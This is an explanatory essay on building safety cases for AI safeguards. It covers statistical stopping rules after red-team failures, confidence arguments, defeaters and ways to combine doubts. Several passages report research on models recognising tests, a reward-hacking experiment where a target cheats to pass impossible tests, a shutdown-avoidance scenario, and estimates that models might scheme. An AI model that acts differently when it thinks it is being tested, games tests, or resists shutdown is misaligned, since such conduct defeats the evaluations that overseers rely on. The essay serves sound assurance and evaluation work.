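Developers usually patch a failure and test again. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this practice for a reactor protection system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than 0.1% of demands. If all failure rates are treated as equally likely before testing, the system must handle 4,602 demands in a row without failing. If it fails before then, engineers must fix the fault, and someone must decide how long the next test should be.

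One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it discards the system's earlier failures along with its earlier successes. A system that is repaired and retested enough times could eventually pass by luck, as could one that is red-teamed again after every patch.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record and assume that the fix has left the failure rate unchanged. With one failure, the system needs 6,635 demands in total. If it failed on the 1,000th demand, it must pass another 5,635, which is more than the original test required. But if it failed on the 4,602nd, it needs only another 2,033.

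Littlewood and Wright prefer to set a target for the probability that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failing. That probability is closer to what a regulator wants to know, and targeting it makes every retest longer than the original test, no matter when the failure happened. For a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure, the initial requirement is again 4,602 demands, but a single failure raises the total to 9,229.

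Discarding the earlier record after a patch could make a large difference for the developer in the example. Suppose two of five runs found holes, the developer patched them, and the next five runs were clean. If the developer discards the earlier runs and treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the next run will be clean is 86%. If the developer keeps the earlier runs and gives the patch no credit, the chance is 75%. The old failures therefore belong in the safety case, even if only the runs after the last patch count towards a clean result.

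Littlewood and Wright give no credit for a fix because, they argue, nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate, and faults' contributions can differ by several orders of magnitude. They also admit that their rule isn't conservative in every way, since a bad fix can introduce a new and worse fault. This is a concern for AI safeguards because retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it responds to others.

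*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) combines this approach with worst-case priors. Each prior that fits the assessor's statements defines an inference problem, and Salako and Muhammad find the lowest answer among them. In the comparison below, the assessor accepts the probabilities that a uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, but assumes nothing about how probability is spread within each range.

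| Failures so far | Total demands, rate below 0.1% | Total demands, next 46 clean | Next 46 clean, worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The worst-case prior makes the initial requirement ten times larger, even though the assessor's stated beliefs agree with the uniform prior. This is partly because the assessor is very sceptical, giving only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 0.01%.

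### Too pessimistic?

Results like these can make the method seem too pessimistic to be useful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that once a fleet of self-driving cars had caused 43 deaths, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods to support a claim about the fleet's failure rate. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges can lose all confidence that the rate is in the lower one after a single failure. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability on a rate of exactly zero and the remaining probability on a rate close to 100%. The failure rules out a rate of zero, so no number of later successes can restore the assessor's confidence.

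Bishop and colleagues concede that an assessor who says only that the failure rate is probably below *ε* doesn't believe it is exactly *ε*, and that most experts would lower their estimate after thousands of tests without a failure. But the method can never support a bound below *ε*, and when the tests may be correlated, it can even count those successful tests as evidence against the system.

The assessor can avoid this by claiming more about the failure rate. In the example with *φ* = 0.05, confidence after 6,000 clean tests was only 2%. If the assessor can also justify a 25% probability that the failure rate is below 0.01%, as part of the 50% already assigned to rates below 0.1%, confidence after the same 6,000 tests is 74%. But the assessor has to defend the 25%, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are bad at estimating such extreme probabilities.

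They think experts would find it easier to judge the chance that a simple, formally verified system has no faults. This is of little use for a language model. Salako and Zhao say that even the machine-learning software in cars can't be expected to be fault-free. A developer might claim that a small component, such as a program that blocks all network access, has no faults, but could hardly claim this about a model's refusals. The safeguards in the example therefore belong in the column where confidence eventually falls rather than levelling off.

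Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint. They say a result of zero means the assessor's evidence hasn't ruled out a very bad system, and that the remedy is better evidence. Experience with other high-risk technologies somewhat supports their caution. In *How to reason about Risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

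The defence works if people read the result as a lower limit on the chance that the system is good enough. They can accept a limit of 2% after 6,000 clean tests without believing that the actual chance is that low. The figure shows that the assessor's assertions don't exclude a correlated failure to detect problems, so the developer has reason to spend its money on checking the attacker and the judge instead of on more tests. A regulator who used the figure as a best estimate could reject a sound system in favour of one with fewer tests.

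The result is also conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate generally differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next thousand demands. A developer that needs both figures has to calculate them separately, because a figure derived from the other would not be guaranteed to be conservative.

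### From random demands to chosen attacks

These methods come from operational testing, in which engineers draw tests at random with the same probabilities as events in real use (the operational profile). For the reactor, engineers picked a type of accident, such as a pipe break, and then details such as its size and location. They could estimate how often each would occur, and the breaks didn't depend on the software's weaknesses. But an attacker looks for requests that will get dangerous help, so the share of randomly chosen requests that get it puts no limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

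The developer could apply the profile to attackers instead of requests. Each test would be a complete misuse attempt by a novice, drawn at random from the novices who might try. If 300 novices all failed, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. But 300 runs of one attacking model are more like 300 attempts by the same person, so they don't support that bound. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent novices would succeed. If that person published the method, the success rate for everyone else would rise.

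A developer might argue instead that its red team is stronger than any novice, so the failure rate in testing is higher than the rate in use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists "stress-tested" among the arguments that engineers use when certifying critical systems. This argument would make a representative sample of attackers unnecessary, but it is only as strong as the evidence that the red team would think of everything a novice might try.

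The statistics also assume that someone can tell correctly whether each test was clean. In the reactor case, all sides accepted this. In red teaming, checking every apparent success by hand removes false alarms but does not find successes that the judge missed. The developer can estimate how many were missed by checking a random sample of the responses that the judge labelled harmless. The 3/*n* rule does apply here, because the developer draws the sample at random. If 300 responses sampled from 10,000 all prove harmless, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1%, or 100 missed successes among the 10,000. A claim that there are none needs a much larger sample.

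Independence was easier to defend for the reactor because emergencies are rare and the system resets between them. Red-team runs with new seeds and no shared memory also start afresh, but they still share an attacker and a judge, so the assessor should include a *φ* greater than zero. The Klotz model suits whole runs better than single attempts, because it keeps the failure rate constant, while an adaptive attacker's chance of success changes as it learns.

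The failure rate must also stay the same after testing. A developer can freeze the model and its safeguards, and repeat the tests whenever it changes them, but attackers will learn new methods while the system is in use. A bound from one month's tests may therefore be out of date the next month, even if the developer hasn't changed the system.

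## Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the red-team attacker resembles real attackers, the judge misses few successful attacks, and the system does not change after testing. A safety case has to defend each of these assumptions. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed making that defence in a separate argument.

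### Two linked arguments

Engineers usually wrote one long argument that included anything that might bear on safety, mixing claims about how a device prevents harm with claims about staff training and document reviews. According to Hawkins and colleagues, these arguments tended to ramble, and the engineers left out necessary steps and overlooked weaknesses. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the official review, which found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

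In the 2011 proposal, the safety argument contains only claims about the system that bear directly on preventing harm. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The two are linked at assurance claim points, which are marks on the safety argument's diagram at each step the reader is asked to accept. These steps include using claims to support a higher claim, relying on background information such as a list of hazards, and citing evidence.

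At each point, the developer gives grounds for believing the step, identifies the assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that lower justified confidence in it), and shows that the remaining deficits are tolerable. The developer does this twice for evidence, once to show that it is free from flaws and once to show that it is the right evidence for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues observe that showing the evidence is free from flaws is generally easier.

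A developer can reduce an assurance deficit by changing the system's design, restricting how people use it, adding an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or collecting more evidence for the confidence argument. The developer can justify leaving a deficit by showing that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety case barely depends on the point in doubt. The effort spent on a deficit should be in proportion to the risk.

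Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They would accept this deficit because nobody has reported such faults and tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy. Another is that patients might alter their pumps. Hawkins and colleagues point out that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

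The lack of reports is weak support in both cases because it depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported the problem. A clean red-team run can be weak support for the same reason. The tests and the pump's checks are better reasons because someone can measure how well they work. When Hawkins returned to the example in 2025, the answer to the tampering worry was that testing before release had shown the pumps to be tamper-proof.

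### A confidence argument for the red-team evidence

In the running example, the developer moves from five clean runs to the claim that a persistent novice could not get around the safeguards. A confidence argument for that step might read as follows:

1. The result is free from flaws. The developer set the number of runs in advance and lists all of them, and the logs show that every search ran to completion. People checked every apparent success, along with a random sample of the responses that the judge had labelled harmless.
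2. The result is the right evidence for the claim. The attacker found deliberately reopened holes at a known rate, and did at least as well as people with a novice's time and resources. The goals resemble what novices would ask for. The model behaved the same way in more and less realistic versions of the test, and the public will get the version that the developer tested.
3. The developer looked for gaps. People outside the red team listed reasons why five clean runs might be misleading.
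4. The remaining gaps are tolerable. For each one, the developer explains why it probably doesn't hide a failure, or which other safeguard would limit the harm if it did.

Good records are nearly enough to establish the first part. The second requires experiments that the red-team exercise doesn't include. If the developer hasn't done them, the resulting gaps belong in the list of deficits. The table groups the main deficits by whether repeating the exercise would reduce them.

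| Deficit | Does repetition help? | Counter-measure | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few seeds | Yes | Run the whole exercise again from new seeds | The interval for the share of runs with a verified failure narrows to a width set in advance |
| Few attempts per goal | Yes | Raise the budget | Searches for planted flaws usually succeed well before the budget runs out |
| Attacker weaker than real ones | No | Add human experts and attackers based on other models | On systems with known holes, the red team finds at least as many as capable outsiders do in the same time |
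| Biased judge | No | Improve the judge and check samples of its verdicts by hand | The judge rarely disagrees with people about responses from this system |
| Target recognises the test | No | Make the test more realistic | The failure rate stays the same, within a narrow interval, as realism rises |
| Deployed system differs from the tested one | No | Test the public version and repeat the test after each change | Version records match, and the same attacks give the same results on the live service |

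Red-teaming can miss flaws because the budget is too small or because the attacker is too weak, and the results look the same either way. Developers can help distinguish the two by planting known flaws and raising the budget. If the attacker finds more of the planted flaws with each increase, the budget was too small. If the share found levels off at, say, 60%, the attacker probably can't find the rest, and more attempts would waste money.

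Two of the deficits also occur in ordinary software testing. Hawkins and colleagues list several reasons why tests can fail to support a claim, including a faulty oracle (whatever decides whether a test has passed) and testers unknowingly testing a different version of the system. A language model used as a judge is a new kind of oracle, and probably a harder one to check, since its mistakes can depend on the style of the response.

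They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. Suppose the developer cites an automated red team and a human one, but the same judge scored both sets of transcripts. Any kind of successful attack that the judge fails to recognise will be missing from both results, even though they look independent. Confidence arguments written for one piece of evidence at a time would not reveal this, so someone has to compare their lists of deficits.

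### Realism and test recognition

A target's recognition of the test is a particularly awkward deficit because the target may not mention it, and *Petri 2.0* counted mainly the cases where it did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair, one of each type, more than 70% of the time. The models therefore contain information that separates the two types, but a probe can't show that they act on it.

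In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asking it which was the test. This method doesn't rely on what the target says. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked wrongly, so it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

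The experiment tested for reward hacking, which here meant cheating to make a program pass its tests. In each of five scenarios, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program so that it passed an impossible test, without changing the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% with the ordinary version of Petri, and rose to 32.8% when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. The share of audits in which the target cheated did not change significantly.

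This is the kind of evidence the table requires, and it is mildly reassuring. If Sonnet 4.5 had been behaving well only because the tests looked fake, it would probably have cheated more as they became more realistic. But each condition had only 50 audits. If the target cheated in between 10% and 50% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 12 to 20 percentage points, even if all the audits were independent, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

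The judge could still correctly tell the tests from real use about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in, so results at middling levels of realism may not carry over. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, it cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the error bars were large.

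Better props don't help much when the scenario itself is suspicious. In another test, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real resources alone, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources then brought it only to 19.3%. (These figures come from a comparison with a more varied set of real conversations.)

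The developer in the example faces the same difficulty, because a request for dangerous help is suspicious in itself. Anthropic distinguishes such cues, which come from the task, from avoidable ones in the environment, such as implausible users or tools that give inconsistent answers. If the request alone makes the model cautious, the test isn't misleading, because a novice who makes the same request will meet the same caution. Kissane and colleagues found that two Claude models mistook a real user's harmful request for a test in about 1% of cases. The test is misleading if the model reacts to cues from the environment, which are missing when the public uses the system, or to requests that are more blatant than a novice's would be.

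Realism can also make a test worse at finding failures. In *Petri 2.0*, several models took less unrequested initiative after Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the temptations now came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. In a safety case, that decline could be mistaken for good behaviour. A developer that makes its tests more realistic should therefore measure again how often the tests detect planted flaws.

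All of this evidence comes from a small part of what models do. Kissane and colleagues studied coding tasks and compared each audit with only 25 to 30 real transcripts. Their attempts to make chat-based audits more realistic failed. The deficit therefore remains open for a public chat assistant like the one in the example, and the developer has to say so or find another way to test it.

### Doubts as defeaters

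Assurance 2.0 treats the same doubts more strictly. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Anyone reviewing the case can attach one, such as "this attacker would miss attacks spread over several accounts". In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the claim a defeater points to counts as unsupported until someone investigates the doubt, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe.

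If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim stands again and the defeater stays in the file as a comment for later readers. If the investigation confirms it, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. Even a confirmed defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false. For example, showing that the attacker is weak doesn't establish that the safeguards can be bypassed.

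Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the method to AI, also leave a claim unsupported when an investigation is inconclusive. This makes it hard for red-team evidence to support a claim, because doubts about blind spots are difficult to confirm or rule out.

The remaining option is to accept the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow this only if the likelihood of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst consequence, is below a threshold of concern. They call a doubt above the threshold significant, and the developer can't leave it in place. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. A group of them is manageable if its total stays below the threshold. Negligible doubts don't matter even in large numbers.

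The developer could plausibly classify the small number of seeds as a minor deficit, since it can calculate what a few more runs would add. A blind spot shared by every run would be significant by most standards, because its probability is unknown and its worst consequence is serious harm. More clean runs with the same attacker don't rule it out. The developer could try to rule it out with different attackers, or change the system so that a missed hole does less damage, for instance by monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. It could also claim only that attackers like the ones it tested would fail, which is easier to defend but doesn't justify a public release on its own.

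These strict rules work only if somebody raises a doubt. The Assurance 2.0 software treats each step as sound until someone links a defeater to it, so a complete case that nobody has challenged passes the validity check just like one that has survived many challenges. A reader can tell the two apart only if the developer has kept the refuted defeaters in the file.

Adding defeaters isn't necessarily a sign of rigour. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks for a written reason whenever someone includes or dismisses one. The risk of inflated confidence is greatest with methods that measure confidence by the share of defeaters resolved, as some do. A developer that lists 50 defeaters and resolves 49 might seem to have an excellent case, even if the remaining one concerns the blind spot.

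### What practitioners do about doubt

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases in industry. (An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security.) All 19 relied on review by colleagues or outsiders, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method for assessing confidence to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".

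Interviewees thought better of defeaters. One interviewee's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it first tried doubting them systematically. It found about 25 problems it had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. But interviewees complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and no agreement on whether to leave resolved ones in the document. Some think a resolved defeater adds confidence, while others worry that it invites criticism from readers who don't know the method.

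Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, so 12 out of 19 may overstate how common defeaters are. Fourteen interviewees had used confidence assessments to communicate with interested parties, but only six described using them to support a decision to deploy. An AI developer could likewise write a thorough confidence argument that does not influence the release.

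Hawkins thinks the process matters more than the notation. The main worry is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Many organisations leave the search for objections to a reviewer at the end, when changing the design is expensive. In Hawkins's method, each time the people writing the safety case break a claim into smaller ones, they list the serious challenges to that step and decide how to answer them before going on.

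There are five possible answers to a challenge:

- rebut it with argument or evidence
- change the system or the safety argument
- add a confidence argument
- add an argument about how people will operate the system
- monitor the system in use for evidence against the claim

For the developer's red-team evidence, the last two are easy to forget. No test before release can rebut the challenge that attackers will invent new methods afterwards, but the developer can commit to watching for them and say what it will do when it finds one. Hawkins also requires reviews by people who didn't help to write the safety case, and updates for as long as the system is in use. The method has so far been tried only on a simple infusion pump example. Its answer to the stopping problem is to concentrate on challenges that could really threaten the case, which still leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever writes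 the case.

That judgement requires people who understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that deadlines and AI-written documents will produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody really understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should write a short statement defending their understanding of it, including what they don't grasp and whether that matters. They drafted such statements for a fictional robotics company, along with ways of testing the decision-maker, but haven't yet tried the tests on anyone.

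### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York doubt that AI safety cases are really safety cases. They object to the reliance on tests, and they also argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries while leaving out much of the method behind that record. If none of the techniques carry over, the record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

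AI safety cases most lack attention to the whole life of the system. In safety engineering, a case starts with a study of what could go wrong, develops along with the design, and remains in use until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues warn that a document written at that stage can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves what the developer has already built.

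Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent, since some AI researchers consider only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who would decide when it could.

A defender can reply that these early safety cases are only sketches. Feakins and colleagues themselves describe them as theoretical, and AISI's researchers have called theirs "sketches" and "templates". A sketch can help identify the evidence a full case would need, even though it doesn't certify that a system is safe, and a later draft can supply a missing step in the argument. The alternative that Feakins and colleagues offer is also a sketch. It covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to be aligned, and its evidence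 comes from published research rather than from the records of one system.

The reply is weaker against the complaint about timing. If a template begins with a finished model, filling it in more carefully won't add the decisions the developer made during training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, so omissions in the sketches could carry over into real decisions.

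Those earlier decisions could make the red-team result less critical for the developer in the example. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's training to limit what it can contribute to weapons. If the model could provide little dangerous information, a gap in the safeguards that every run had missed would be of little use to a novice, and the safety argument would depend less on whether the attacker had a blind spot. The researchers don't expect this to remove the danger completely, because the training data is too large to clean perfectly. The developer would also have to test the model with the safeguards switched off to show how much dangerous information it could still provide.

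## Combining doubts across the whole safety case

The conclusion of the developer's safety case depends on more than the red-team result. For instance, the list of dangerous topics has to be complete, and the public has to get the version that the developer tested. Small doubts about each part of the case add up. Nešić (2021) describes the idea of treating a claim as true once the calculated confidence in it passes a threshold. If an assessor did this for seven claims, and each just passed a threshold of 95%, the chance that all seven are true could be as low as 65%.

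### The sum of doubts and the product rule

The doubt in a part is the probability that it is false, so 95% confidence leaves a doubt of 5%. In a sound argument, the conclusion is true whenever all the parts are true, so it can be false only if at least one part is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. For parts with doubts *d*₁ to *dₙ*, therefore,

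confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)

This lower bound on confidence in the conclusion is 1 minus the sum of the doubts. If the doubts total more than 1, the bound is zero and provides no support for the conclusion.

The derivation doesn't assume that the doubts are independent, and the sum is exact when no two parts can be false together. Two independent doubts of 10% give a combined doubt of 19%, rather than the 20% given by the sum, because there is a 1% chance that both parts are false. Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyberattacks, mistakenly list independence among the rule's assumptions and say that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent.

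The product rule multiplies the confidences instead, which requires independence unless the assessor judges each part on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, since *P*(*A* ∧ *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*). Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors do this implicitly, because every claim in a sound case has to be true. They also give an example where independence fails, in which one operating system keeps a computer's tasks apart in both time and memory, so a fault in it could undermine both claims.

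| Two parts, each with 10% doubt | Chance that both are true |
|---|---|
| Never false together | 80% |
| Independent | 81% |
| Always false together | 90% |

When every part of a safety case has to hold, doubts that coincide reduce confidence in the whole case less than separate doubts do. If a faulty judge would undermine several parts of the developer's case at once, the product rule probably makes the case look weaker than it is.

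For small doubts, the two rules give nearly the same result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations, six parts with 1% doubt each give 94% overall confidence under both rules. With 10% doubt each, the product rule gives 53% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 40%.

### A seven-part example

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The fragment has seven parts, and Barrett and colleagues made up the confidence levels for illustration.

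| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the supporting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| The steps follow one another without delay | – | 80% |

The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0%. The product rule gives 17%. An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts are related can say only that the chance of all seven parts being true is between 0% and 60%, the confidence in the weakest part.

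To reach 95% confidence overall with equal confidence in every part, the developer would need about 99.3% in each, whichever rule it used. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult. The fragment also belongs to a much larger case, and if the developer added up the doubts, a case with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each.

Multiplying confidences or summing doubts lowers the score of thorough cases most, because they have more parts. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument in which every claim rests on four others, four levels deep, with 99% confidence in each of the 256 parts at the bottom. The product rule gives 7% confidence in the top claim, and summing the doubts gives zero. A vaguer case with fewer parts could easily score higher. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand when smaller steps have stronger justifications, but Barrett and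 colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. They say that the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure. They still think the rules suit some kinds of step, and give Barrett and colleagues' chain of detection, revision and shutdown as their example. The developer's case has the same form, since every part has to hold.

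### Repeatable numbers

Both rules need a number for every part. Barrett and colleagues tried getting these numbers from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini. They gave each copy an expert role, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked it how likely a particular doubt was to be justified. They then showed the copies a summary of the group's answers and let them revise their own, stopping when the answers were close together or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

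The panel assessed each of eight doubts about the cyber-misuse case ten times. The standard deviation between repeats was only 4 to 7 percentage points. The average estimate was between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts, and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning.

This consistency doesn't make the estimates accurate. All 50 copies are the same model, so averaging their answers won't remove its misconceptions. The procedure also encourages agreement by showing each copy what the others said. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that always reporting medium confidence would also be repeatable without measuring anything.

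Barrett and colleagues checked the panel's accuracy on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. But these were general questions whose outcomes are now known, and nobody can look up whether an attacking model has a blind spot.

The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, which is a drawback for a safety case that needs 99.3% confidence in every part. If the target is 95% overall, overestimating the confidence in a single part by five points uses up all the allowed doubt.

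### What the red-team part does to the whole case

Suppose the developer's case has seven parts, and the developer is 99.3% confident in each of the first six. The seventh is the claim that the safeguards have no hole a persistent novice could find. The developer is 80% confident in this claim, which is about what five clean runs supported in the earlier example, assuming a 20% chance of a blind spot and a 50% prior.

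The six strong parts contribute 4.2 percentage points of doubt and the red-team part contributes 20, so the lower bound for the whole case is 75.8%. The product rule gives 77%. Even if the developer removed every doubt from the six strong parts, the result would be only 80%, because the seven parts together can't be more likely to hold than the weakest one alone.

More clean runs with the same attacker would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would raise confidence in the red-team part only to 83% and the bound for the whole case to 79%. To reach 95% for the whole case, the developer would need 99.2% confidence in the red-team part, because the other six parts account for 4.2 of the 5 percentage points of doubt allowed. Starting from 50%, that requires a likelihood ratio of 124, which is possible only if the chance of a blind spot is below about 0.8%.

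Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier report calculates the chance of failure by multiplying the doubt about whether the system has a dangerous fault by the chance that such a fault causes a failure, so a doubt of 24% doesn't mean a 24% chance of disaster. A fault does no harm if nobody finds it, but the developer can't assume that a fault is unlikely to cause a failure when attackers are looking for faults and can share what they find.

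### When either of two arguments would be enough

The developer can get past the 80% limit by adding another argument that would be enough on its own. For example, tests with the safeguards switched off might show that the model knows too little to help a novice. Engineers call a case with two such arguments multi-legged, and each argument is a leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, examined how diversity between the legs affects confidence. If the doubts about the legs are independent, they can be multiplied. A 20% doubt about the safeguards and a 30% doubt about the model's lack of knowledge would then give a 6% chance that both legs fail.

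Independence is hard to justify, though, because the same judge may have scored both sets of tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this judge can't recognise dangerous answers in some specialised field, in which case both legs fail. If the legs are otherwise independent and their total doubts are still 20% and 30%, the chance that both fail rises to 8.9%. Adding more legs that depend on the same judge could not bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

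| How the two legs are related | Chance that both fail | Lower bound for the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 90% |
| 5% chance that a shared judge undermines both | 8.9% | 87% |
| Safeguards leg fails only when the other does | 20% | 76% |

The bottom row is the worst case, in which the second leg adds nothing. Shared doubts make backup arguments less useful, but in a chain where every part has to hold, shared doubts do less damage than separate ones.

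Bloomfield and Rushby multiply doubts as part of their new method. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, which gives 89.5%.

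That is less than the 95% from testing alone. If the only worry is that the legs aren't independent, the result is too low, since each leg would be enough by itself. Another formula in the same report uses the confidence in the better leg as a lower bound when the legs overlap, which would be 95% here. An assessor could use that bound instead of treating a lack of independence as if it made both legs worthless.

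### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Extra evidence can also reduce confidence, even if it is entirely favourable. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a protection system that is supposed to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The argument has two legs, a long test without failures and a formal verification that the software meets its specification.

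One leg relies on the oracle that scores the test and the other on the specification, and either may be wrong. These doubts are probably related, because anyone who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the oracle too. In one reasonably plausible example, adding a second leg still cut the doubt left by the first to a third. In other examples, a second leg lowered confidence in the claim even though it succeeded.

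A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It uses Littlewood and Wright's cautious assumption that any software passes verification against a wrong specification. It also assumes that software with even a minor fault always fails verification against a correct specification.

| Possibility after a clean test | Before verification | After passing verification |
|---|---|---|
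| Correct specification, flawless software | 5% | 33% |
| Correct specification, adequate software with minor faults | 85% | 0% |
| Wrong specification, adequate software | 4% | 27% |
| Wrong specification, inadequate software | 6% | 40% |

The assessor is 94% confident that the software is adequate before verification, but only 60% confident after it passes. Flawless software is so rare in this example that a pass is more likely to mean the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether experts judging real systems would run into this problem. A long clean record lowered confidence for a similar reason in the earlier example with correlated tests.

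### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer methods

Bayesian networks can represent these connections. A network has a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact directly affects another. For each node, the assessor supplies the probability of every possible value given the values of the nodes that point to it. Software then calculates how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. The developer could include a node for the judge's reliability, with arrows to the results of both legs, so any doubt about the judge would weaken both legs.

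The drawback is that the assessor has to supply many probabilities. Littlewood and Wright's network has only six nodes, but it needs 12 parameters even after they simplified it. One method that Graydon and Holloway reviewed needs nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for every step of the argument.

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. In ordinary probability, 60% confidence in a claim means a 40% probability that it is false. A Dempster–Shafer assessor can assign 60% to the claim and 5% to its being false, and leave the other 35% uncommitted. This is useful when an attacker of unknown ability finds no flaw in the safeguards, because that result is weak evidence that they are sound but isn't evidence that they are flawed. The theory has rules for combining such assessments, but they usually assume that the evidence is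 independent, and in safety cases it often isn't.

### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve proposed methods for quantifying confidence, most of which used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. They reproduced the worked examples where they could, then varied them to see whether the methods still gave sensible answers. They found implausible results for nine methods. They could not reproduce any worked example for two of the other three, and the last one's example was unsuitable for this test.

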